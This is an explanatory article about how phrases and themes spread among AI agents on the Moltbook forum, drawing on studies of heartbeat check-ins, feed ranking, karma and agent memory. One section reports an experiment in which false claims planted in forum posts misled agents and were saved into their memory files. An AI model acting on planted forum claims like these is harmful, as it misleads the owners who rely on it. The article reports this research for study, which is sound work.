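# How themes and memes spread through populations of forum-reading AI agents

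## What is an agent forum, and what counts as a theme spreading on one?

An agent forum is a website on which AI agents write the posts, reply to one another and vote on what they read. The best known is Moltbook, which opened in January 2026 and looks much like Reddit. The same phrases, jokes, post formats and topics soon appear there across many accounts. Agents may be copying one another, but agents that have never read each other's writing can also produce the same joke, and the two cases look alike to an observer.

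### What an agent consists of

An agent here is a language model run by software that lets it read, remember and act, in this case by posting on a forum. The language model that writes the text is called the agent's base model. Claude, GPT and Gemini are families of base models, and many agents can share a single base model. The rest of the agent is the scaffold, which consists of a program that feeds the model text and carries out the actions it writes down, and saved text files that hold its instructions, a description of its personality and notes from earlier sessions. Two agents on the same base model can write quite differently if their files differ, or be nearly identical, even with different owners, if neither owner changed the defaults.

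Posting on a forum does not retrain an agent's base model. Apart from its training, the model can draw only on its context window, the text it is given when it writes its next output. When an agent visits a forum, the scaffold puts some posts into that window alongside the instructions and any notes it loads. The window is finite, so the scaffold eventually drops or summarizes older material. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes one of the most upvoted early posts on Moltbook, in which an agent complained in Chinese about losing information this way. The agent had forgotten that it already had a Moltbook account and had registered a second one. A phrase that an agent read on Monday can therefore shape its writing on Tuesday only if the phrase is in its context window then, for example because the scaffold loaded it from a memory file or the agent encountered it again.

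Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. An owner installs it on a computer, connects it to a base model and talks to it through an ordinary messaging app. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes it as "built around skills", which are folders of written instructions for particular tasks. The project, which has a lobster theme, was called Clawdbot until 27 January 2026, then Moltbot for three days, then OpenClaw. Moltbook's name comes from Moltbot.

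### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026, although the earliest posts in the research archives are dated 27 January. Moltbook works like Reddit, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which covers the longest stretch of the site's life. An agent posts in a submolt, a topical community such as m/gaming, and other agents vote the post up or down and comment on it. Comments can reply to other comments, so discussions form trees. Agents can subscribe to submolts and follow one another. The votes an agent receives add up to its karma. The site can rank posts by score, which puts some posts in front of far more agents than others.

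Agents do all this through an API, an interface that takes requests from programs, and many check the forum on a schedule called a heartbeat. Humans are only supposed to watch, but a person with an account's key can send the same requests by hand. In February, Moltbook added a puzzle meant to filter these people out, but they can pass it by giving it to an AI.

Meta agreed to buy the site on 10 March 2026, and Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* that its team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. Meta did not disclose the price, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. The sale had no visible effect on the volume of posts, but a change to the software reduced it. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the site's first 40 days, found that daily posts halved after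 the heartbeat was redesigned at the start of March. Any difference between Moltbook in February and Moltbook in April may therefore partly reflect the change in schedule.

The large numbers in news coverage of Moltbook count registered agents, and they are a poor guide to how many take part. Moltbook had more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). At the time of its sale it claimed 2.8 million, of which human owners had verified just under 200,000, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*. By June the total was about 2.9 million. In February, researchers at the security firm Wiz examined an exposed database and traced the site's 1.5 million accounts at the time to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 accounts each.

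An active agent is one that has posted or commented. De Marzo and colleagues collected posts and comments up to 6 October 2026 and found 184,909 such accounts, roughly 6% of the June registrations. These accounts had written 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments in 33,324 submolts. The comment count overstates how much conversation took place, because spam bots had flooded 33,578 of the posts, and those few threads held about half of all the stored comments.

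The number of weekly active agents on Moltbook has also fallen more than tenfold from its peak of nearly 124,000 during the launch. In early October 2026 the site still took in about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of accounts a day were writing for the first time. A separate archive had recorded 175,886 posting accounts by mid-April. The two collections differ in coverage, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that nearly every agent that has ever written on Moltbook first did so within eleven weeks of the launch. Much of the research describes those first weeks, when the site had far more active agents and newcomers than it does now.

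Other agent forums exist. In August 2026, Rheingold (2026), a longtime writer on online communities, drew attention to 1F916, a public forum that has no accounts and identifies each agent by a key. According to its front page, nothing stops a human from posting by hand. Rheingold gave no figures for its size, and Moltbook remains by far the main source of measured evidence about agent forums.

### Umbrellas and yawns

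When rain starts over a crowded square, two hundred people open umbrellas within a minute. From above, the opening umbrellas might even seem to travel across the square, because the edge of the shower does. In a waiting room, one person yawns, then the person opposite, then two more. In both cases, people in a group do similar things close together in time. The other umbrellas would have opened without the first one, but most of the later yawns probably wouldn't have happened without the first yawn.

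The rain is a common cause, something that makes several people (or agents) do the same thing without contact between them. The yawning is contagion, because one person's yawn brings on another's. On a forum, contagion means that an agent adopts a phrase because it was exposed to another agent's use of it. An exposure is one occasion on which the phrase was in the agent's context window. A cascade is a series of adoptions in which earlier ones make later ones more likely.

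A motif is any phrase, image, topic or post format that recurs. A meme is a motif that spreads because agents copy it from one another. Researchers can find and count motifs with a text search, but showing that a motif is a meme is much harder, because they have to infer that copying caused it to recur. Exposure alone isn't enough evidence. An agent that uses a phrase after reading it might have used it anyway, just as a man who opens his umbrella after seeing others open theirs would have opened it once he felt the rain.

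In the early summer of 2026, a large number of agents began using a small public wiki outside Moltbook to help one another with a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) compares what each agent wrote with the wording already on the page it was editing. Two labels coined on the wiki were in use for the fourth round of the test, "R4" and "#4". Agents still wrote "R4" 5% of the time on pages that contained only "#4", and they wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time on pages that contained only "confirmed". De Marzo et al. interpret these exceptions as the agent's own habit, meaning what it would have written whatever the page showed. Habit explains more of the capitalization than of the labels, because a model already has tendencies in how it capitalizes before it reads the wiki, but it has to pick up a newly coined label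 somewhere.

### Six ways to get the same joke

Suppose that in one week forty Moltbook accounts post jokes about lobsters shedding their shells. The case is invented, but each explanation below could explain real motifs on the site.

The agents may have copied the joke, with one writing it and others writing their own versions after it appeared in their context windows. Or they may share a base model that tends to produce this joke whenever the word "molt" is in its context. A population whose members run on the same or similar models is a monoculture, and its members can write similar posts without having read each other's. Shared instructions would have the same effect, for instance if the default personality file that thousands of owners left unedited mentions lobsters.

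Sorting can also make a community more uniform without changing any single agent. This happens if a submolt for lobster jokes attracts agents that were already writing them and the rest leave. Outside events can give agents a shared theme too. OpenClaw became Moltbot the day before Moltbook opened, and an agent whose own software had just taken a name from molting could joke about it without getting the idea from a forum.

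Finally, a person may have told the agents to post the jokes. The average owner has 88 accounts, so one instruction could have produced all forty. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that humans were behind most of the early posts that made the site famous, which were about machine consciousness and hostility to humanity.

Of these six explanations, only copying is contagion. Shared models, shared instructions and outside events are common causes. Human operators can play either role. A person who sends one instruction to forty accounts is a common cause, while a person who plants a single joke that other agents then pick up has started a cascade. The explanations can also combine. An operator could plant the joke, votes could lift it to where thousands of agents see it, and a shared base model could make them all unusually likely to repeat it. For most motifs, the useful question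 is how much each explanation contributed.

### What the public record contains

To answer that question, researchers mostly work from copies of Moltbook's public data. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes one such copy in detail. The archive's program collects the site's 50 newest posts every two minutes and never posts or votes. The release it documents covers 78 days, from 27 January to 14 April 2026, and contains 2,615,098 posts and 1,213,007 comments. Each post is listed with its text, time, submolt, account, score and number of comments. Each account is listed with its self-description, karma, follower and following counts, and whether a human has claimed it.

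That is enough to find and date motifs, with some care. The most prolific account posted 14,165 times, and one post in seven shares its title with another post by the same account, so a phrase can appear in thousands of posts without having spread beyond one account. Counting accounts is therefore safer than counting posts. Posts are also concentrated in a few communities. The catch-all submolt m/general, which every new agent joins by default, holds 60% of them, and two communities devoted to minting crypto tokens hold another 19%.

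The archive also has gaps, which matter most when tracing who used a phrase first, because the earliest use in the archive may well not be the earliest on the forum. The program's makers estimate that it caught fewer than a tenth of new posts on 9 February, the busiest day. Comments are even less complete. Of the posts that had received comments, only 24% have any of them in the archive.

Better collection would fix those holes, but it would not supply what the site never publishes, above all a log of reading. The archive has no field for which posts an agent loaded before it wrote, so researchers have to guess every exposure on Moltbook from timing and placement. Agents that read and never write are invisible, so nobody can say how many saw a motif without repeating it. Votes appear only as totals, without voters' names. The archive also keeps only the latest score collected for each post,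 so it cannot show how prominent a post was when another agent might have come across it. It doesn't include the agents' instructions or the names of their base models either. Gautam and colleagues did collect some data on who follows whom, but they have withheld it because it might reveal which accounts belong to the same person.

These gaps matter because three of the six rival explanations (shared models, shared instructions and human operators) depend on facts about an agent that its posts do not disclose. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that public traces alone cannot show how far agents on Moltbook act on their own decisions and how far their users steer them.

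The wiki is a rare partial exception. An agent there could look only at the page it was editing and a list of the latest edits, and the complete history of both survives. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia could therefore work out what was available to each agent just before it wrote, but not which parts the agent had read.

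## How does a scheduled check-in turn readers into posters?

Agents on Moltbook mostly read the forum because a timer starts a routine called the heartbeat. The instructions that send them to the forum also prompt them to vote, comment and perhaps post before the visit ends, whereas a person can read a forum for years without writing anything. The heartbeat also largely determines which posts are in an agent's context window when it writes.

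### One check-in, step by step

By default, OpenClaw's timer fires every 30 minutes, or every hour for owners who sign in through an Anthropic account, according to the technical appendix of *Agents of Chaos* (2026). OpenClaw then sends the model a short standing message, which *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints. The message tells the agent to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and answer with a fixed code if nothing needs attention. OpenClaw hides that code, so the owner sees nothing when a check-in is uneventful.

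HEARTBEAT.md is a to-do list on the owner's computer. To sign an agent up for Moltbook, the owner gives it Moltbook's skill file, a set of instructions that includes an entry for the agent to copy into the list. Willison reproduced the entry as it stood on 30 January 2026. The agent has to fetch another file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server, follow it, and then record the time of the visit. Moltbook can rewrite that file without changing the entry on the owner's computer, and every agent picks up the new wording at its next visit.

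The agent requests posts only at this point. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a security study by Zenity Labs, describes a heartbeat file, probably from the second half of February, that contains three requests. They return the 15 newest posts from the communities and agents that this agent follows, the 15 newest posts on the whole site, and the top 10 posts in the hot feed. The results go into the context window as text, in the same layout for every agent.

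What happens next is easiest to see in a check-in file that Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, wrote themselves and published in full. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week in the spring of 2026, with a check-in every 20 minutes. At each one, the agent had to carry out seven steps in order:

1. Look at its notifications and answer comments on its own posts.
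2. Fetch the 25 newest posts and pick three that interest it.
3. Comment on them, solving the site's arithmetic puzzle whenever one comes back.
4. Upvote whatever it finds interesting.
5. Follow any agent it has upvoted several times.
6. Write a post, if it has something to say.
7. Save the time of the visit.

An agent that follows this list has to comment, though posting is optional. Moltbook's own file was looser. In the version that Zenity Labs examined, the suggested time to post was "when you have something to share", and an agent could finish a visit without writing anything.

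Two features of this routine matter most for the spread of motifs. First, agents with different owners and jobs all read a short list of posts just before they write, and these lists overlap. This is especially true of the hot feed, which moved so slowly in February that agents fetched the same posts at one check-in after another. Second, the exposures add up quickly. Each of Wilson and colleagues' agents ran about 400 check-ins in the week, enough to bring some 10,000 post listings into its context window. However, the last step has the agent save only the time of its visit, not what it read.

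### Thirty minutes or four hours?

Published accounts disagree about how often agents visit Moltbook, partly because two intervals are involved. OpenClaw's timer wakes the agent, and Moltbook's entry in the agent's to-do list sets how long it should wait between visits. On 30 January that entry read "every 4+ hours". An agent on default settings would have woken every half hour, compared the time with its last recorded visit, and skipped Moltbook at seven out of eight wake-ups.

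Moltbook then shortened the wait to 30 minutes on 5 February, according to *Form Without Function*, which compares 41 archived snapshots of the site's instruction files taken between 30 January and 5 March. Even after that, the file that Zenity Labs examined suggested checking the feed only "every few hours", so an agent that followed this literally would have fetched the instructions far more often than the posts. Owners can also set their own schedules or tell an agent to post at any moment, so irregular timing can be a sign of human control.

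New posts on the forum typically got their first comment within a minute. Agents that check in only every four hours can respond this quickly as a group because their timers are not synchronized. If 10,000 agents each visit once every four hours, at scattered times, one arrives every 1.4 seconds on average, so an agent can see a new post almost at once. Heartbeats probably don't explain all of the speed, since Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments.

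Replies became slower after agents began visiting more often. *Form Without Function* compares the weeks before and after 5 February and finds that the median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds, while the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%. It suggests that agents produced new posts faster than they commented on them. That is plausible, but on 8 February, within the same week, Moltbook also limited new agents to 20 comments on their first day, and their average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. The comparison can't separate the effects of the shorter interval and the comment limit.

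### Do agents do whatever is on the checklist?

In early March, a redesign of the heartbeat file replaced its eight-step checklist with a four-step one. The new version made replying to comments on the agent's own posts the top priority and added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Daily posts halved after the redesign.

*Form Without Function* attributes the drop from 33,868 posts a day to 17,616 directly to the new line. However, it has only four days of data from after the change, and posting had been unusually high before then. On 25 February, Moltbook introduced the arithmetic puzzles and relaxed its advice against following many agents, and posts jumped from about 12,000 a day to about 32,000. Some of the fall in March may have been that surge fading.

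The study also concludes more broadly that agents carry out the steps on the checklist and ignore advice elsewhere in the instruction files. Its main example is upvoting helpful posts, which the skill file had long recommended with little visible result. The March redesign made upvoting an explicit instruction in the heartbeat file, but the share of comments with at least one upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The instruction to answer replies had no visible effect in the four days. Authors took part in 13.1% of their own threads before the redesign and 12.7% after. Agents respond strongly to hard limits such as the cap on new accounts, but the evidence that they reliably do whatever the checklist contains is much weaker.

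Instructions can also make agents behave alike without ordering them to do anything. In all 41 snapshots, every example of how to submit a post sends it to m/general, where most posts ended up. Much of that total is automated token-minting posts, so the examples are only part of the reason. Still, an agent that copied the example would have chosen the same community as thousands of others without reading any of their posts.

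### What an agent keeps from a visit

Several early studies of Moltbook concluded that its agents were learning from one another. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. The researchers collected 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,379 agents from 27 January to 18 February 2026. They used automated classifiers to label the topics and emotions of the English texts. To compare comments with the posts above them, they used embedding similarity, a numerical measure of how close two texts are in meaning. They also inspected how OpenClaw assembles the text a model receives, using one agent, Corvus, as their example.

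Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before Corvus sees a single post, its context window already holds about 25,300 of them:

| Material in the window | Tokens (approximate) |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw's general instructions | 9,600 |
| Descriptions of the tools it can use | 8,000 |
| Records of its activity on Moltbook | 3,750 |
| Files on its personality, owner, memory and tasks | 3,430 |
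| Moltbook's current instructions | 500 |

A post of 200 tokens adds less than 0.8% to this. It enters only the agent's temporary memory, and reading it does not save it. By Dube and colleagues' account, the agent therefore reads the forum at each check-in as if for the first time, which they call "goldfish-horizon cognition". If learning means a lasting change in behaviour caused by another agent, forum posts can't produce it by this route. But agents that have just read some of the same posts will use some of the same words, which can look like learning to an observer.

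Dube and colleagues think the standing files explain much of the rest. OpenClaw's default personality file includes lines such as "You're becoming someone" and a reminder that the agent wakes up fresh each session. Topics in which agents discuss themselves made up 10% of the forum's topics but 21% of its posts. When three of the researchers labelled a sample of posts by hand, the automated label for whom or what a post was about matched the majority's choice only 35% of the time, so these figures are shaky.

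The experiment by Wilson and colleagues gives firmer evidence that the files matter. They gave five agents the same base model and the same check-in file and varied only the personality file. The average length of what the agents wrote ranged from 9 words, for a character meant to speak rarely, to 261, for one meant to explain things. Each personality had only one agent, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

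The posts' share of the context window is a poor measure of their influence. A ten-word question from an owner takes up even less of the window, yet it determines the subject of the answer. To measure the posts' influence, researchers would have to change which posts an agent reads and compare what it writes, which Dube and colleagues did not do.

Forgetting doesn't rule out contagion either. Suppose one agent reads a new phrase, uses it in a post, and then forgets it. An hour later another agent reads that post and does the same. The phrase has passed through both agents even though neither remembers it, because the forum stored it in between. Dube and colleagues similarly compare the stream of posts to an external memory that all the agents share. But a motif that spreads this way has to keep appearing in feeds. Once it stops appearing, it remains only in old posts that few agents request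 and in whatever the agents saved.

How quickly an agent forgets also depends on its settings. Dube and colleagues describe the session as ending with each check-in, but Zhang and colleagues, who studied a slightly older version of OpenClaw, found that heartbeats run by default in the same session as the owner's conversation. A post can therefore stay in the context window until the session resets or OpenClaw trims it. A change proposed on 16 February would remove uneventful check-ins from the session record. Wilson and colleagues' agents kept one session across check-ins, and OpenClaw summarized the older part only when the window was full, at 128,000 to 200,000 tokens depending on the model. An owner can also schedule visits with a cron job, a separate kind of timer, and have each visit start in a new session.

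Depending on the software, an agent may forget a post as soon as the check-in ends or keep it for many check-ins. In Hermes Agent, for example, a heartbeat belongs to one conversation and stops when the owner resets it, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

### How often forum posts reach long-term memory

Dube and colleagues suggest giving agents a permanent store for what they read, to test whether lasting memory would let them learn from one another. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this. They built a private copy of Moltbook and ran five OpenClaw agents on it, all based on Claude Haiku 4.5 but with different personalities. During a heartbeat, each agent read a discussion containing one of nine false or misleading claims about software, finance or academic literature. The researchers then gave the agent a task on which the claim could mislead it,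 and counted how often that happened.

When the task followed in the same session, the claim's influence depended heavily on its context. Zhang and colleagues varied whether the author was a moderator or an ordinary user, and whether the comments all agreed or included at least one doubt. Agreement among the comments mattered more than the author's status. A doubtful comment sharply reduced the claim's influence even when a moderator had posted the claim. If every comment supported it, a claim from an ordinary user kept much of its influence. When a moderator posted the claim and all the comments agreed, the agent with a bold personality followed it in 61% of runs and the sceptical one in 17%. Letting the agents search the web made little difference overall.

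A claim could last beyond the session only if the agent wrote it to a memory file. Zhang and colleagues kept both cues in place, gave the agents unrelated tasks, and then varied how strongly the owner asked them to save what they had learned. They then started a new session and set the task. They did this first with agents that had been sent straight to the misleading post, and then with agents that had browsed a community where it was one of 20 posts. The table gives the results without web search.

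| Owner's request | Saved, sent to the post | Misled later | Saved, one post in 20 | Misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint to note anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request to save what it learned | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request to review the session and save useful findings | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

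Of the two conditions, browsing is closer to an ordinary check-in, and there the claim reached memory in fewer than a third of runs, even after the strongest request. Web search lowered the later effect further, from 17.8% to 11.1% in that row. Each figure comes from 45 runs (five agents and nine claims), so small differences mean little. For instance, the dip from 17.8% to 13.3% in the browsing condition is only two runs.

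The row of zeros fits Dube and colleagues' account, since agents that only browsed saved nothing. But the zeros may understate how much agents save on computers where they run for weeks. Depending on its settings, OpenClaw can prompt the model to store lasting memories before it compresses a long session, so an agent could save something from the forum without its owner asking. Wilson and colleagues compared agents with and without lasting memory on Moltbook itself, and the results were mixed. Among agents with cautious rules, the one without memory wrote in 11 communities and the one with memory in 4. Among agents with freer rules, the one without memory wrote in 5 and the one with memory in 8. Each combination had only one agent, so the reversal could easily be chance.

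It's also uncertain how far Zhang and colleagues' rates apply to motifs. A recommendation about which software version to install has an obvious later use. A joke or a post format usually doesn't, so agents may save those less often. The experiment measured what the agents later told their owners, but to pass on a saved motif, an agent would have to use it again in a post.

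## How do votes and feed ranking decide what agents see?

An agent on Moltbook loads only a few short lists of posts at each check-in, so post ranking largely determines which motifs it sees. Moltbook's published code appears to rank posts by votes and age, as Reddit does, but the ranking agents encountered in February 2026 behaved very differently.

### The feeds an agent can request

Moltbook's published server code offers posts in four orders: hot, new, top and rising. The new feed starts with the latest post, and the top feed starts with the post with the most votes. The hot feed combines votes and age, so a recent post with a few votes can appear above an older one with many. The check-in file that Zenity Labs examined uses only the new and hot feeds.

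An agent can also request a personalised feed, which contains posts from the submolts it subscribes to and the agents it follows. The server doesn't predict what the agent will like. Zenity Labs found this feed nearly identical to the sitewide list of new posts, because new agents all start with the same default submolts and most posts in those came from m/general. Subscribing to smaller submolts barely changed the feed. The default submolts had more than 100,000 subscribers, while most others had between a handful and about 1,300.

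Zhang and colleagues note that a submolt's owner and moderators can pin or feature a post. Everyone else influences the order by voting. Agents can also look up an author's karma, but Reddit's hot formula uses only a post's own votes and posting time.

### How the hot formula trades votes against age

Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, gives a formula that amounts to this for any post with more upvotes than downvotes:

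> hot score = log₁₀(net votes) + posting time in seconds ÷ 45,000

Net votes are upvotes minus downvotes, and the posting time is measured from a fixed moment in December 2005. If the net votes are zero, the first term is zero. If they are negative, the formula subtracts the logarithm of their absolute value. Newer posts start with higher scores, so older posts slide down the list even though their own scores don't fall with age.

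The first term rises by 1 whenever the votes grow tenfold, and the second rises by 1 every 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours. A post therefore needs ten times the votes to tie with one posted 12.5 hours later. For example, a post from 11:30 last night with 100 net votes ties with a post from noon today with 10. The table shows how long an old post can stay ahead of new posts that have one vote each.

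| Net votes on the old post | Time until a new post with one vote catches up |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 hours |
| 100 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 37.5 hours |
| 7,858 | 48.7 hours |
| about 4 × 10³² | 17 days |

The fourth row is the highest upvote count that *Form Without Function* found on any post from Moltbook's first 40 days. After about two days, Reddit's formula would have ranked even that post below a new post with a single vote.

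Miller derived a similar formula from a simple model of a reader who visits at random times and gets nothing from a post they have already seen. The chance that the reader hasn't seen a post falls exponentially with its age, and falls faster for readers who visit more often. Reddit's divisor of 45,000 seconds suits someone who visits every 5.43 hours on average. By the same calculation, the divisor would be about 33,000 for agents that visit every four hours and about 4,100 for agents that visit every 30 minutes. With the smaller divisor, a post with ten times the votes of another would rank equally with it if it were only 69 minutes older.

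A designer can make a feed turn over even faster. In the simulated forum of *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), the divisor is 800, so a post with ten times the votes of another makes up for being just over 13 minutes older. The software also leaves out posts an agent has already commented on. It then adds a separate random amount to each remaining post's score for each agent, so that the agents don't all crowd onto one post.

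### Why the same posts stayed on top for 17 days

Zenity Labs reports that Moltbook's public code refers to a Reddit-style hot ranking. But some posts had held leading places in the live hot feed for more than 17 days, and the rest of that feed and the hot feeds of other submolts were similarly static. On Reddit in 2014, most front-page posts were less than 12 hours old, according to *The window of virality on Reddit* (2014).

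Under Reddit's formula, a 17-day-old post would need more than 10³² times as many votes as a new post to rank above it. The live site must have been using a different formula or applying this one incorrectly.

Small changes to the formula don't solve the problem. The leading posts had between 43,000 and 113,000 comments, but even if the server had counted every comment as a vote, 113,000 comments would have kept a post ahead for only 63 hours. A version of Reddit's code reprinted on Coderwall moves posts without a net upvote to the bottom of the list. More than half of Moltbook's posts had no upvotes, so this version would have hidden most of them from the hot feed. But a new post with a single upvote would still have ranked above one from 17 days earlier.

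Moderators may have pinned some of the leading posts, but pinning is unlikely to explain whole feeds across many submolts. Perhaps age had no effect on the live ranking, which would have made the hot feed a copy of the top feed. Zenity Labs concluded only that the live code either differed from the public code or wasn't working as intended. The data behind *Form Without Function* include a hot score for posts, so researchers could try to work out the real formula by comparing the scores with votes and posting times.

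### How long a new post stayed visible

New posts disappeared from view quickly. When automated crypto posts were flooding m/general, Zenity Labs found that an ordinary post stayed among the 15 newest for less than a minute. At other times it stayed there for roughly five to ten minutes.

The shorter figure fits the volume of posts. At the late-February rate of about 32,000 posts a day, 15 new posts arrived every 41 seconds. An agent that loaded the 15 newest posts every half hour had about a 1 in 44 chance of seeing any given post. If it also loaded the hot feed each time, a post that stayed there for 17 days would have appeared 816 times. In early October, at about 10,000 posts a day, the 15 newest posts still covered only about the last two minutes.

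A new post could stay visible by reaching the hot feed before it dropped off the newest list. Zenity Labs estimated that it would have needed about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to reach the top 10. Many agents would have had to check in within that minute and independently upvote it.

### How unequal the attention was

*Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that upvotes were distributed more unevenly than posts among accounts in Moltbook's first 12 days. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member of a large group has everything, was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. Accounts that joined early received a disproportionate share of upvotes. The study attributes this to a feedback loop in which visible votes and trending feeds bring more votes to posts that already have them.

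Early accounts also had more time to collect votes, so their lead doesn't prove that such a loop exists. A hot feed that keeps old posts at the top would produce the same advantage even if agents ignored vote counts. Experiments have directly tested whether the counts themselves sway agents.

Over a longer period the inequality looks less extreme. In October, De Marzo and colleagues extended their February analysis to eight months of data. They found that comments per post have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that most posts get few comments while a small number get hundreds or thousands. With threads flooded by spam bots removed, their fitted curve implies that, among posts with at least 100 comments, discussions ten times as large are about 17 times rarer. The range they cite for Reddit implies that such discussions are only five to eight times rarer there, so huge discussions were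 relatively less common on Moltbook than on Reddit.

Attention to a post also faded as the post aged. De Marzo and colleagues measured the percentage growth in a post's comment count during each half hour. This growth rate was roughly inversely proportional to the post's age, so at ten hours it was about a tenth of what it had been at one hour. Their best-fitting curve is somewhat steeper and puts it nearer a seventeenth. Earlier research had found a similar pattern on Twitter, and De Marzo and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism governs attention among both humans and agents.

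The layout of the feeds offers a simpler explanation for the decay, because posts on Moltbook leave the newest list within minutes. Boredom may explain why people lose interest in a post, but an agent can't be bored with a post it has forgotten. However, the decay looked much the same for posts from each month between February and August, even though the number of competing posts changed a great deal, which counts against the layout explanation. The analysis also leaves out posts with 100 or more comments, which are 0.49% of posts but have about 62% of all comments. These include the kind of post that stayed in the hot feed for weeks.

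### Why comments outgrew votes

An agent that returns to a stuck post can comment on it again, but upvoting it again cancels the first vote. An agent that comments and upvotes at 48 check-ins in a day therefore leaves 48 comments and no vote. Zenity Labs gives this as a reason for the very high comment counts at the top of the hot feed. According to Glama's *Moltbook MCP Server*, a third-party tool for connecting agents to the site prevents accidental un-voting by removing a vote only when the agent explicitly asks.

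A post could have many comments and almost no upvotes. *Form Without Function* describes one with 2 upvotes and a listed total of 99,463 comments. It attributes the gap to the check-in routine, which didn't include upvoting until March. Bots that flooded threads must also account for some of the largest comment totals.

After removing the flooded threads, De Marzo and colleagues still found that a post with ten times as many comments had, on average, only about 6.2 times as many upvotes. On Reddit, by contrast, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments. A general reluctance to upvote can't explain the difference, because halving the upvotes on every post wouldn't change the ratio between large and small discussions.

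They tested four other explanations, and the gap survived all of them:

- Downvotes might be cancelling upvotes in large discussions. But downvotes were only 0.31% of votes, and their share didn't rise with the size of the discussion.
- Agents might be voting for well-known authors whatever the size of the discussion. The gap remained among authors with similar karma, and it was widest for those with the most.
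- Votes might stop early while comments keep coming. After one day, however, posts had 99.4% of the upvotes and 98.3% of the comments that they would have after three.
- Arguments might attract replies without approval. In fact, votes lagged slightly more in discussions where the comments mostly agreed.

Cancelled votes, which were not among the four, could produce the pattern if larger discussions attract more repeat visitors. De Marzo and colleagues excluded threads with very few distinct authors, which removed the clearest cases, but comparing upvotes with the number of distinct commenters would test the idea properly.

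If the hot feed depends on votes, as Reddit's does, a motif that agents discuss a lot gains less visibility than you would expect from its comment count. Votes do even less to order comments, since 97.3% of the comments in *Form Without Function*'s data had no upvotes.

### What karma measures

The typical agent in that dataset had 1 karma, while the average was 29. The account with the most karma had about 235,000 and only four posts. Four posts with the record number of upvotes would have earned about 31,000, so the rest must have come from somewhere else. *Form Without Function* concludes that somebody gave the top accounts their karma outside the normal voting system. Comments or deleted posts could also have supplied some of it.

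Of everything the study measured, an author's karma best predicted whether a post would get a response. This is partly circular, because a successful post raises its author's karma. Researchers disagree about whether karma also attracts followers, which would increase an author's exposure because the personalised feed includes posts by agents the reader follows. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) concludes that agents prefer to follow authors with high karma, but *Form Without Function* found a correlation of only 0.001 between karma and followers. Both could be right, because a few accounts with enormous karma can hide a relationship that holds for most others.

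### Would personal recommendations show agents different things?

Many human platforms try to give users different feeds by predicting what each one likes. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, tested whether such predictions would work on Moltbook. They used the first nine weeks of the site's public archive to predict which submolts an agent would post or comment in for the first time during the tenth week. Nine methods each ranked submolts for every agent. The table shows the average share of an agent's new submolts that appeared in a method's top ten suggestions. It covers the five methods that the researchers also tried with karma, giving more weight to activity that had earned votes.

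| Method | Without karma | With karma |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest the busiest submolts | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| Suggest submolts that share members with the agent's current ones | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Suggest submolts used by similar agents | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Learn a taste profile for each agent | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Combine a taste profile with the content of posts | 1.3% | 3.8% |

Suggesting the busiest submolts to everyone worked about as well as the best method, and better than learning each agent's tastes. More data on an agent didn't help. For agents with at least 100 recorded posts and comments, the taste profile found 0.2% of their new submolts, compared with 0.8% for the method based on shared members. Agents' self-descriptions were almost useless. For example, an agent that called itself crypto-native didn't reliably appear in crypto submolts.

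The researchers suggest that agents have weak preferences because many share a base model, their files rarely mention what they like to read, and they forget most of what they read. They couldn't test these explanations with the public archive. Agents may also join busy submolts simply because those appear in their feeds.

The test also excludes every submolt an agent had already used, so it does not count repeated visits to a favourite community, which are an important sign of preference. Even the best method missed more than 94% of the new submolts. Despite these limits, the results give little reason to expect that a feed based on predicted tastes would show agents very different posts from a popularity ranking.

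### Which motifs a stuck feed amplifies and which it starves

When a hot feed stops changing, it mostly amplifies motifs from the posts that reached it first. Agents that join weeks later see the same few examples of successful posts each time they check in. Thousands of agents can then copy a phrase or format directly from one old post. The result may look like a long chain of imitation even if none of them has read another's version.

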